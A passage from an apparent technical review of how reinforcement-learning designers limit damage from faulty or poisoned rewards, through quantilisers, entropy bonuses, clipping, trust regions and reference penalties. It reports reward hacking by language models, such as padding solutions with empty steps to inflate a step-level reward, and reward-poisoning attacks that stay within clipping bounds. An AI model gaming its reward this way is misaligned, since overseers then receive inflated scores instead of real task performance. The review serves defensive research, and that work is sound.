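A quantiliser differs greatly from a softmax policy when the trap is rare. Suppose the base distribution takes the trap once in 1,000 choices and otherwise takes actions worth 1, and the trap appears to be worth 11. A softmax policy at τ = 1 that uses this distribution as its reference takes the trap 96 per cent of the time. A 0.1-quantiliser takes it at most 1 per cent of the time, even if the trap appears to be worth a million.

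*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The question is awkward for an exploration bonus, which is meant to make the agent do things outside its usual behaviour. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilises separately at each of ten steps, a particular harmful sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely, so the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful.

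Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to the corrupt reward model, in which an agent observes false rewards in some states. Their agent explores until it has visited every state, chooses at random among the states with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays in the chosen one. The best threshold depends on the number of corrupt states q and the total number of states |S|:

δ = 1 − √(q/|S|)

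The average regret per step is then at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))². With 1,000 states of which one is corrupt, the threshold δ is 0.968. The proof assumes that high rewards are common enough for at least 32 states to pass this threshold. At most one of them is corrupt, so the agent usually lands on an uncorrupted one, and its regret is at most about 0.06. An ordinary reward maximiser can lose nearly all the available reward under the same conditions.

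These conditions favour the agent, since good states must far outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues give a more general version with a weaker bound, but they consider it impractical because it needs too much data and computation. Count bonuses and prediction errors also change as the agent explores, so the agent could not measure every state's reward once and then compare them.

### Random actions and random outcomes

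The same paper shows why softmax and ε-greedy exploration do not offer a comparable guarantee. Suppose one of n actions leads to a good state and the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. A random action most likely leads to the corrupt state, so more randomness does not help. A quantiliser that chooses between the two states, instead of between the actions, goes to each half the time.

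Everitt and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. The researchers compared ε-greedy Q-learning, Q-learning with softmax action choice, and quantilisers with three thresholds, over 100 runs of a million steps each. The table shows average rewards for two of the settings.

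| Agent | One goal: observed | One goal: true | Four goals: observed | Four goals: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.009 | 0.92 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 | 0.035 | 0.66 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.378 | 0.92 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.049 | 0.92 | 0.765 |

Softmax earned about four times as much true reward as ε-greedy with one goal and twelve times as much with four, but the amounts were tiny. An agent that stood on an empty tile throughout would have earned 0.1, more than softmax earned with one goal and about as much as it earned with four. Softmax also gave up over a quarter of the observed reward.

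The quantilisers did much better with four goals. Their results varied greatly between runs, as expected of an agent that picks one tile and stays there. With one goal, an agent equally likely to pick the goal or the corrupt tile should average about 0.45. The quantiliser with δ = 0.8 averaged only 0.049, so it cannot have been choosing evenly between them.

### What randomness costs

Randomness also lowers the return when the reward is correct. In the two-action example without a trap, the softmax policy at τ = 1 earns 0.73 instead of 1. The loss in a single decision is at most τ times the policy's entropy, so a low temperature keeps it small. Designers who want a capable agent therefore have a reason to keep the temperature low, but the guarantee is weakest at low temperatures. For much the same reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects methods that make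 an agent optimise less strongly. It argues that they restrict planning and execution everywhere, which significantly reduces performance, and it does not expect the safety benefit to justify the loss.

Random moves can be dangerous too. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of stepping off a ledge at each step has an 87 per cent chance of falling within 200 steps. In a navigation task by Eysenbach and Levine, adding random noise to a deterministic policy helped the agent get round a new obstacle, but also took it into heavily penalised areas. The maximum-entropy policy avoided this by acting almost deterministically near those areas and more randomly later on. It could do so because the training reward included the penalty. If a reward omits a hazard, the entropy bonus gives the agent no reason to be careful near it.

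The entropy bonus can itself be the faulty intrinsic reward. Suppose the agent in the noisy-TV example has four possible actions and no screen to watch. Walking straight to the goal is still worth 0.82. Acting at random forever while avoiding the goal earns an entropy bonus of α ln 4 at every step, worth about 139α in total. Once α exceeds about 0.006, wandering is worth more than going straight to the goal. At α = 0.1, wandering is worth 13.9, so the agent loses far more by finishing the task than it gains. Penalising divergence from a uniform policy avoids this particular incentive, because the agent cannot accumulate positive reward from the penalty by prolonging the task.

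Agents with a maximum-entropy bonus received lower rewards in FourRooms, which is consistent with the bonus doing some harm. The "pessimistic" reward that Eysenbach and Levine propose for uncertain environments carries a related risk. It includes the entropy of the next state, so it would reward the agent for seeking unpredictable outcomes, such as those of a noisy TV. If every state is equally noisy, however, this term is a harmless constant.

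When a language model is rewarded for confidence, an entropy bonus directly counteracts the faulty reward. If the model receives β times its negative entropy as a reward, and the designer adds an entropy bonus with weight α, the two terms sum to (α − β) times the entropy. Adding the bonus is therefore equivalent to reducing β by α, and the confidence reward is cancelled when α = β.

### Entropy lost during training

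A policy that starts out random may become less so during training. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on tool use and competition mathematics. GRPO, a variant of PPO, removed nearly 90 per cent of the policy's entropy. RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question, removed considerably less.

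Entropy falls because an action's probability is correlated with its advantage. Raising the probability of an already likely action lowers the policy's entropy, while raising that of an unlikely one increases it. A pretrained model tends to assign higher probability to good answers, so training mostly reinforces likely actions. RLOO makes one update with each batch of answers, whereas GRPO made two passes over each batch in many smaller updates, which amplified the fall in entropy.

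PPO's clipping slows the loss of entropy but does not stop it. Petrenko and colleagues prove that if the probability ratios stay within 0.2 of 1, the entropy in a given state can fall by at most 20 per cent between one batch and the next. Ten such falls would still remove 89 per cent of it. DAPO, a variant, lets probabilities rise by 28 per cent but fall by only 20, which makes it easier for unlikely actions to become more likely, and it kept much more entropy.

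Numerical precision also affected entropy. Rounding the log-probabilities to a coarse 16-bit format biased the measured ratios upwards, so clipping took effect too early and stopped good but unlikely actions from gaining more probability. After Petrenko and colleagues corrected this bias and switched to a more precise format, DAPO's entropy on one task rose instead of collapsing. The choice of algorithm alone is therefore a poor guide to how random the final policy will be.

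An entropy bonus with a fixed weight does not adapt to such changes. In one method from Petrenko and colleagues, the pressure to maintain entropy is adjusted after every round, doubling if entropy is below its initial level and halving if it is above. Models trained this way scored higher than those trained with plain GRPO, and they learned a second task better afterwards. The rewards in these experiments checked final answers or ran tests on completed work, so the results concern learning from a sound reward. With a faulty reward, preserving entropy could help or hurt, because it would leave more probability on honest answers but also keep the model trying unusual ones, which might lead it to a loophole.

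None of the experiments cited here varies entropy alone under a faulty intrinsic reward. The corrupt-tile experiment comes closest, but its faulty reward was a task reward, and ε-greedy and softmax differ in how they randomise as well as how much. The agent that learned to hallucinate the oracle in *NetHack* trained with an entropy term, but the experiment had no comparison run without it. A direct test could train SAC with a curiosity bonus in an environment with a noisy screen, vary only the temperature, and measure the extrinsic return. It would need matching runs without the screen, because temperature affects how well an agent learns even when its reward is sound.

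## Reward clipping and normalisation

Clipping and normalisation change the size of the reward before the agent learns from it, whereas an entropy bonus does not change the reward but limits how closely the agent follows it. Designers adopted clipping and normalisation mostly to keep training stable, and any protection against a faulty reward is a side effect.

### Four ways to resize a reward

| Operation | Formula | Original purpose |
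|---|---|---|
| Clipping, as in later versions of DQN | max(−1, min(1, r)) | One learning rate for games with very different scores |
| Division by a running scale, as in RND | r / σ | A bonus of similar size across environments and over time |
| Squashing with a sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r₀)) | Steadier training of language models and less reward hacking |
| Clipping a learned internal reward | max(q − p, 0) | Less noise from a reward model that is still learning |

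Here σ is a running standard deviation, which RND computes over intrinsic returns instead of single rewards, and r₀ is the reward for a reference answer. In the last row, q is the probability a learned model assigns to the right label, and p is the chance of guessing that label blindly.

Differences in reward scale make learning harder. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest scores in Atari games range from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball*. Larger rewards produce larger errors in the value estimates, and so larger changes to the network. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) measured the effect in the simple game Catch. When all rewards were multiplied by 1,000, A2C scored 0.002 on its own and 0.996 with a normalisation method called Pop-Art. With the original rewards, both versions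 scored above 0.97.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduces Pop-Art, which rescales the values that the network learns to predict and simultaneously adjusts the network's last layer so that the unscaled predictions stay the same. This helps with stability but doesn't protect against a faulty reward, because the agent's objective is unchanged and a policy that hacks the reward still has the highest return.

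### Single errors and endless loops

If a sensor fault produces a single reward of 100, clipping reduces it to 1, so the bad reading no longer dominates what the agent learns. Clipping doesn't change the rewards from a loop that gives 0.5 at every step, because each one is already within the range. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop's return is still 50, far more than the return from a goal that gives a reward of 1 once.

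Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report such a loop in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train a small language model on mathematics problems. The reward combined a check of the final answer with a weighted score from a learned model for each reasoning step. The language model learned to pad its solutions with empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one example, the useful steps scored 0.93 to 0.98 and the filler shown scored 0.12 to 0.20, but there were so many steps that the return reached 146. Each score estimates the probability that a step is correct, so none can exceed 1, and DQN's clipping would have had no effect.

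Gao and colleagues bounded the total reward instead. One of their methods replaces each step's score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. With η = 0.7, a step that scores 0.95 receives 0 and one that scores 0.2 receives −0.5, so extra steps can never raise the return. Their other method rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so most terms cancel in the sum. Both methods stabilised training, but the first favours solutions with fewer steps, since a model can avoid penalties by writing less. Only the check of the final answer counteracts this bias.

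Clipping can also make a sound reward faulty. Suppose a goal worth 10 is 20 steps away, a goal worth 1 is 5 steps away, and reaching either ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, their values are 8.2 and 0.95. Clipping rewards to 1 changes these values to 0.82 and 0.95, so the agent now prefers the goal worth 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, which DQN clips to 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a clipped agent maximises how often it receives rewards, not their sum, and sometimes plays in a qualitatively different way. Designers cannot assume that clipping will suit other environments, although *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that ignoring the size of rewards happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

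Clipping the extrinsic reward but not the intrinsic bonus, as Burda and colleagues did with the game score, can make an agent easier to distract. In the noisy-TV example, a goal reward of 10 kept the agent away from the screen up to a β of about 0.16. Clipping the goal reward to 1 lowers that threshold to 0.016 if the bonus is left unclipped.

### A scale that follows the bonus

Exploration bonuses usually need some form of normalisation. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) tried four fixed scaling factors between 0.001 and 1 and found that they worked poorly because the size of the bonus drifted during training. *RLeXplore* (2024) compared three options: no normalisation, division by a running standard deviation, and min-max scaling, which maps the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. Without normalisation, agents failed to explore with almost every bonus. Min-max scaling was the more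 robust choice in *Super Mario Bros*. Both comparisons measured how well agents explored, not whether they could stop following a faulty bonus.

Dividing the bonus by σ is equivalent to replacing β with β/σ, so the effective coefficient grows if σ shrinks as the bonus fades. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) estimates σ from a moving average that gives each new batch of experience a weight of 1 per cent, so the estimate mostly reflects the last few hundred batches. Suppose all bonuses halve every 1,000 batches. After 10,000 batches, the raw bonus is about a thousandth of its original size, but σ has shrunk almost as much, so the normalised bonus is nearly as large as at the start. *DEIR* (2023) gives each new round of experience a weight of 10 per cent, so its estimate adapts even faster. An average over all of training would adapt more slowly and let the bonus fade.

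Designers therefore may not be able to rely on a bonus to fade by itself. If normalisation holds a screen's bonus at 0.5 when it would otherwise fade, the screen can keep the agent there at any β above 0.016, just like a screen whose bonus never fades. Normalisation can also make a constant bonus grow. If a noisy screen's raw bonus stays at 0.5 while σ falls from 1 to 0.1 because the rest of the environment has become familiar, the normalised bonus rises from 0.5 to 5. These effects follow from the formulas and are not experimental findings.

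Subtracting the mean, as *DEIR* also does, turns below-average bonuses into penalties, so an agent in familiar surroundings can gain by ending the episode early.

Scaling the task reward along with the bonus avoids some of these problems. *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* multiplies a task reward of 1 by 3r̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is the running average of the normalised bonus. A source that gives a bonus of r̄ at every step forever is worth r̄/(1 − γ), a third of the scaled task reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal up to 109 steps away is therefore worth more than staying at that source. A screen that gives more than three times the average bonus would still be worth more than the goal.

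### Noise in a reward that is still learning

*Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards from a model that trains alongside the agent. One of its three tasks has no extrinsic reward. The agent receives one of 128 labels at random and takes 20 steps through a grid with four rooms. A second network, the discriminator, then predicts the label from the agent's final position. The agent receives a higher reward when the discriminator gives the right label a high probability, so it learns to go to a different place for each label. Each of these behaviours counts as a skill. In the other two tasks, an agent moves a small window over a cluttered image to recognise a digit, and a robot circles a table to count partly hidden objects.

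Early in training, the discriminator predicts poorly, so the agent receives a noisy reward. The agent then behaves in ways that give the discriminator little to learn from, which slows learning for both. The usual reward is log q − log p, where q is the probability the discriminator gives the right label and p is that label's probability before the agent is observed. This reward makes the problem worse because it magnifies errors when q is small. If a perfect discriminator would give a q of 0.01 but the current one gives 0.001, the logarithmic reward is wrong by 2.3, nearly half its maximum of 4.9. The linear reward q − p is wrong by only 0.009, and its maximum is 0.99. Li and colleagues also replace negative values with zero, which gives the clipped linear reward max(q − p, 0). They assume that observing the agent should rarely make the right label less likely.

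Over three runs per setting, agents with this reward learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy in the digit and counting tasks. In skill discovery, they did almost as well as agents with a more complex reward that needs several discriminators. Clipping alone added about 23 of a possible 103 skills, but it raised accuracy on digits by only 1 to 1.5 per cent and made almost no difference to counting. Clipping the logarithmic reward lowered counting accuracy by about 3.5 per cent. With a fully trained discriminator in the digit task, all the rewards worked about equally well, so the advantage of the linear reward came from reducing noise.

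The skill-discovery result is direct evidence that clipping can help when an intrinsic reward is noisy, but it does not show that clipping prevents manipulation. The discriminator's errors averaged close to zero, whereas an agent that exploits a reward model seeks out errors in its own favour. This form of clipping removes only negative rewards, so if the discriminator is confidently wrong in the agent's favour, the agent still receives the full reward.

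### Bounded rewards for language models

Evidence on whether bounds reduce reward hacking comes from language models, whose reward is often a learned model of human preferences. Fu, Zhao and colleagues used PPO to train a small model, Gemma2-2B, on about 33,000 examples in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). Another language model then judged Gemma's answers from before and after this training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the new answers, adjusted for length, where 50 means no change.

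| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.0 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 |

When the raw score was the reward, it kept rising while the answers became long, incoherent or irrelevant. Clipping around the running mean probably failed because the mean, and therefore the ceiling, rose as the model found text with higher scores. A fixed ceiling did reduce hacking.

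The sigmoid weakens the incentive to exploit the score but doesn't remove it, because the ranking of answers stays the same. Raising an answer's score from the reference level to 2 points above it increases the reward from 0.5 to 0.88. Going from 5 to 10 points above adds less than 0.01, which even a small penalty for leaving the reference policy can outweigh. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with min-max scaling but stayed high with the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid did little to improve the best version of the model. Its main benefit was giving designers more time to stop training before the answers got worse.

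The benefit also varied with the learning algorithm and the model. In a second set of experiments, Gemma2-2B trained with A2C ended with a win rate of 40 per cent on the raw score and about 74 per cent on the sigmoid, while GRPO was stable with either. With Llama3.1-8B, A2C was stable with either reward. GRPO led to hacking with both, though the final win rate was higher with the sigmoid (62 per cent against 52). GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which undoes part of any rescaling.

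These results carry over only partly to exploration bonuses. A language model in this setting receives one score per answer, so a bound on the score also bounds the total. An exploring agent collects a bonus at every step, and small bonuses can add up to a large return.

### When an error is too small to matter

Research on reward poisoning asks how much an attacker has to change the rewards to control what an agent learns. In Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker adds an amount δ to the reward at each step, of size at most Δ, to force a target policy on a Q-learning agent. They prove that in a finite environment the agent's action values end up within Δ/(1 − γ) of the correct ones. The attacker can lower the best action's value by that much and raise another's by the same amount. If the best action's lead is more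 than twice Δ/(1 − γ) in every state, the order cannot change. The agent therefore eventually learns the best policy whenever

Δ < (1 − γ) × (smallest lead) / 2

This holds even if the attacker can see the agent's estimates. An intrinsic reward fits the same model, with δ = βrᵢ. If clipping keeps rᵢ between −c and c, then Δ = βc, and a small enough β guarantees that no manipulation of rᵢ can change the policy that Q-learning converges to.

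The guarantee requires a very small bonus. In the noisy-TV example, the agent loses about 0.008 with each step of delay. If this is the smallest lead, the guarantee covers weighted bonuses up to about 0.00004 per step. The agent only starts to stay at the screen when the weighted bonus reaches about 0.008 per step, roughly 200 times as much. A bonus small enough for the guarantee to apply would probably do little for exploration.

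Clipping the total reward does not provide such a limit, because it restricts the range of the rewards the agent receives but not their distance from the true rewards. With a range from −1 to 1, an attacker can turn −1 into 1, a change of 2. If the true rewards lie in the same range, the values of two actions can differ by at most 2/(1 − γ), so the certificate never covers changes larger than 1.

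Experiments confirm that attacks within the range can succeed. Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, trained Sarsa agents in grids where reaching a goal gave a reward of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An attacker sometimes reversed the sign of this reward, and when the probability of a reversal was above 0.4, all the learned policies were wrong.

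Bounding rewards makes some attacks harder. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who can change rewards only when the agent departs from the target policy. If the changed rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attack is impossible for some tasks and target policies. Without bounds, the attacker can force any target policy. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that clipping defeats earlier attacks that relied on huge rewards, but presents new attacks that succeed within the limits. It warns that the failure of the earlier attacks may give designers a false sense of security.

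Rewards can be corrected instead of clipped. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, train a model to predict how likely different rewards are after each action in each state, and use the most likely value to estimate the true reward. Their methods performed best, or within 5 per cent of the best, in 44 of 48 test settings, compared with 11 for the best existing method. The approach relies on errors varying from one visit to the next, so if a screen gives the same false bonus every time, the model will learn that bonus as the correct reward.

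## Trust-region updates and penalties for leaving a reference policy

A designer can also leave a doubtful reward unchanged and limit how far the policy moves in response to it. A trust-region update keeps each new policy close to the one that collected the latest data, while a reference penalty keeps every policy close to one that the designer fixed before training. Language-model training often combines the two, as GRPO does.

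Trust regions limit how far each update moves the policy, because the algorithm estimates the value of actions from data the current policy collected, and those estimates become unreliable as the policy moves away from it. Collecting new data after each update fixes the estimates but does not correct the reward. If the intrinsic reward for watching a noisy screen was too high before the update, it is still too high afterwards, and the next update moves the policy further towards watching it.

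### Small steps add up

Suppose a policy takes a harmful action with probability 0.001 and the reward overrates that action. Suppose also that each PPO update raises its probability by 20 per cent, the edge of the usual clipping range. After n updates the probability is

0.001 × 1.2ⁿ

This reaches 0.85 after 37 updates, and the 38th can take it past 0.9. Narrowing the range to 10 per cent, as Burda and colleagues did for RND, increases the number of updates needed to 72 but does not change the final result.

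PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), limits the KL divergence between successive policies. If the limit is 0.01, then by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any set of actions can change by at most √(0.01/2), or about 0.07, in one update. These changes can add up, so after 15 updates the bound is about 1.06, which guarantees nothing because no probability can change by more than 1.

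The policy can move that fast. If each update raises the harmful action's probability as far as the KL limit permits and shrinks the others in proportion, the first update takes it from 0.001 to about 0.008, and the 18th takes it past 0.9. Multiplying a very small probability adds little to the KL divergence.

A limit on total divergence, by contrast, caps the harmful action's probability however long training lasts. If the policy must stay within a KL divergence of 0.01 from where it started, that probability never rises above about 0.008. Reaching 0.9 would require a total divergence of about 5.9. Designers usually penalize divergence instead of setting a hard limit, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. In a single choice with penalty weight τ, the action's probability reaches 0.9 once its reward exceeds that of the other actions by about 9.1τ. The resulting policy is again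 the softmax policy, with the same guarantee against limited reward errors.

Slower learning still has some value. If a faulty bonus fades within 20 updates, PPO will have raised the action's probability to only about 0.04. A designer who monitors training also has more time to notice a problem. But small steps slow recovery too. If the probability has reached 0.9, it takes 31 cuts of 20 per cent to bring it back below 0.001.

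The starting probability also matters, because an algorithm cannot reinforce an action that the policy never tries. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic graders used to reward language models. It describes arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the grader wrongly accepted any answer with a certain feature. The damage depended on the product of how often the model initially produced that feature and how much reward the feature earned. Rewarding the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent, but the model did not exploit an error that was rewarded only half the time.

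### What PPO's clipping does in practice

TRPO maximises the expected value of ρA, the probability ratio times the advantage, subject to a limit on KL divergence in every state. In practice it limits the average over the states the agent visited, so the policy can still change a lot in a few of them. PPO replaces the limit with its clipped objective. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that this objective cannot guarantee a trust region. At the start of each update the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the first gradient step is the same as it would be without clipping. A large step can move the ratio far outside the clipping range, and clipping does not bring it back.

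Their measurements on a simulated humanoid robot fit this analysis. PPO's largest ratios regularly exceeded the clipping range, while the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed within the 0.07 bound they used for TRPO. They also trained a minimal version of PPO with the same clipped objective but without the extra details found in standard code. Its average KL divergence rose during training, whereas that of standard PPO peaked halfway through and then fell, so details outside the objective had changed the trust region.

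Engstrom and colleagues list nine such details. Two act directly on the reward. The code divides each reward by the running standard deviation of discounted reward sums, then clips the result to a range such as −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. Other details include normalising observations, clipping gradients and lowering the learning rate over time. The researchers tested four of the nine in all 16 combinations on two simulated robots, tuning the learning rate for each. Reward scaling, network initialisation and the falling learning rate had large effects on the results. Overall, the details affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did.

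According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO performed about as well without clipping. This seems to contradict the test by Schulman and colleagues, in which PPO did far worse without it. The results may differ because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of the other implementation details for the unclipped version.

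These findings make claims about PPO's trust region hard to test. Suppose an experimenter finds that a noisy screen attracts PPO agents less than A2C agents. The trust region is one possible cause, but standard PPO code may also have clipped a large bonus before the trust region had any effect. Reward scaling can also make the agent more random, because dividing all rewards by σ > 1 while leaving the entropy weight α unchanged is equivalent to raising that weight to ασ.

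Time limits can matter too, because code that treats a time limit as a true ending gives the agent no credit for rewards that would have followed. In the noisy-TV example with β = 0.1, watching forever is worth 5, but watching for a 100-step episode is worth only 3.2. A comparison of two algorithms should therefore use the same reward processing and time limits for both. It should also record how far each policy moved, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that PPO's policy can move destructively even with clipping.

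### A lower bound on true reward

The case for reference penalties comes mainly from language models trained on learned reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that when a model optimised a small reward model and moved too far from its starting point, its true quality began to fall. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, cite this "overoptimisation" as empirical support for a KL penalty. Gao et al.'s results did not establish when such a penalty is sufficient. Later work looked for conditions under which a penalty works and cases where it cannot.

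Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy under which the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation c. They measure each policy's gain as its average reward minus the reference policy's, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Their theorem is

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − c²)χ²)) / c

Here χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of the new policy's visit frequency divided by the reference policy's, minus 1. It is zero if the two policies behave identically.

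The proof is short:

1. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and call them P for the proxy and T for the true reward. Under the reference policy, the difference P − cT has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − c².
2. Moving to a new policy can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy, multiplied by √χ².
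3. The proxy gain minus c times the true gain is therefore at most √((1 − c²)χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

With c = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the subtracted term is 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, while a proxy gain below 0.6 does not guarantee any improvement. By the second step of the proof, the proxy gain cannot exceed 1 at this distance, so the best possible guarantee is a true gain of 0.5. With c = 0.3, the best possible guarantee would be 0.15.

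The theorem assumes that the new policy takes no action that the reference policy would never take, and that each reward is a fixed function of state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound is not above zero for any policy. In such cases, maximising the bound ensures that the agent does no worse than the reference policy, but not that it does better.

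The distance must also cover the states the agent reaches, not only the actions it chooses there. Suppose a policy has a 1 per cent chance at each step of entering a state it can never leave, and a new policy has a 2 per cent chance. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only about 0.004, but the chance of being trapped within 100 steps rises from 63 to 87 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar example to prove that a broad class of penalties on action probabilities, including the usual KL penalty, cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. The distinction between states and actions matters for an agent exploring a maze, but not for a language model that writes one answer to a prompt, because the answer can be treated as a single action.

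### Five tests of reference penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five settings. In traffic control, the proxy was the average speed of all cars, and the hacking policy parked a car on a slip road, which let the motorway traffic flow freely while the cars behind it waited indefinitely. In pandemic control, the proxy left out the political damage caused by restrictions. In glucose control, it gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. In language-model training, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The fifth setting was a version of the tomato-watering gridworld. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method.

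| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no reference penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

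Without a reference penalty, every agent ended up worse than its reference policy. These agents trained with PPO, and in the four tasks other than language-model training, the software also had a target of 0.001 to 0.02 for the KL divergence of an update. In traffic, glucose and pandemic control, the agents started from a copy of the reference policy, so small steps from a safe starting point did not prevent hacking. The experiment cannot show how often this would happen in general, because the researchers tuned the settings so that agents without a reference penalty would hack the proxy.

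A penalty on actions worked well in traffic, but it hardly improved on the reference policy in the pandemic setting and did slightly worse in glucose control. Penalising differences in the states reached worked better in those two settings. However, the penalty's weight is hard to choose without measuring the true reward. In traffic, a KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −1.33 with a weight of 0.00025, but −45.72 with a weight of 0.0001. The researchers could measure the true reward and pick the better weight, but a designer usually cannot.

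### When a large error costs little divergence

Kwa and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result for KL penalties. They write the proxy as the sum of the true reward and an error, and the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, its average under these policies stays close to its average under the reference policy.

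Suppose the error in the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. A policy could produce an answer with an error above 1,000 once in every 100 answers and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Errors above 1,000 average 1,500, so this policy raises the average proxy reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead produces an error above a million once in every 100,000 answers, the gain is still about 15 but the divergence is only 0.0003. The quality of almost every answer is unchanged. If the error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the first policy would have a divergence of about 5,000.

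The outcome is better if the error has a light tail and is independent of the true reward. Suppose the error and the true reward are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight τ then raises the average of each by 1/τ, so half of the apparent gain is a gain in true reward. Weakening the penalty raises both averages further.

Assuming that the error is independent of true quality is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which mediocre answers have large random errors while very good and very bad ones have none. The highest proxy scores then go to mediocre answers whose errors happen to be large and positive, and strong optimisation selects those answers.

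They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. In one test, they searched for text to which the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave an unusually high score. Putting the highest-scoring text in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. They could not search all possible text, so worse errors may exist. But if reward models have light tails, overoptimisation needs another explanation, and they suggest that errors and true quality are not independent.

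The two theories are compatible because they use different measures of distance. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the error threshold from 1,000 to a million reduces the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but increases χ² from about 100,000 to about 100 million. A χ² penalty would therefore rule out both policies. This protection requires the proxy to have finite variance under the reference policy, because the correlation c is otherwise undefined.

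A bounded reward also rules out this failure. The count bonus never exceeds 1, so it cannot produce the extreme values the argument depends on. Prediction error is unbounded unless the designer clips it. A bounded bonus can still trap an agent through many small rewards, as the noisy screen does.

### Rewards from a coin flip

An algorithm's limits on updates can also change behaviour by themselves. The clearest evidence comes from language models trained on uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with a reward drawn at random for each answer. Gupta and Joshi report that its score on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained on correct rewards.

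Without clipping, updates from random rewards cancel out on average, because a good answer is as likely to have a negative advantage as a bad one. With clipping, they no longer cancel out. If the clipping range is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the upper limit, because its probability cannot rise by more than 11 per cent. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The upper limit therefore mainly holds back unlikely tokens, which lowers entropy. The lower limit raises entropy, because it stops updates from further reducing an unlikely token's probability once it has fallen by a fifth.

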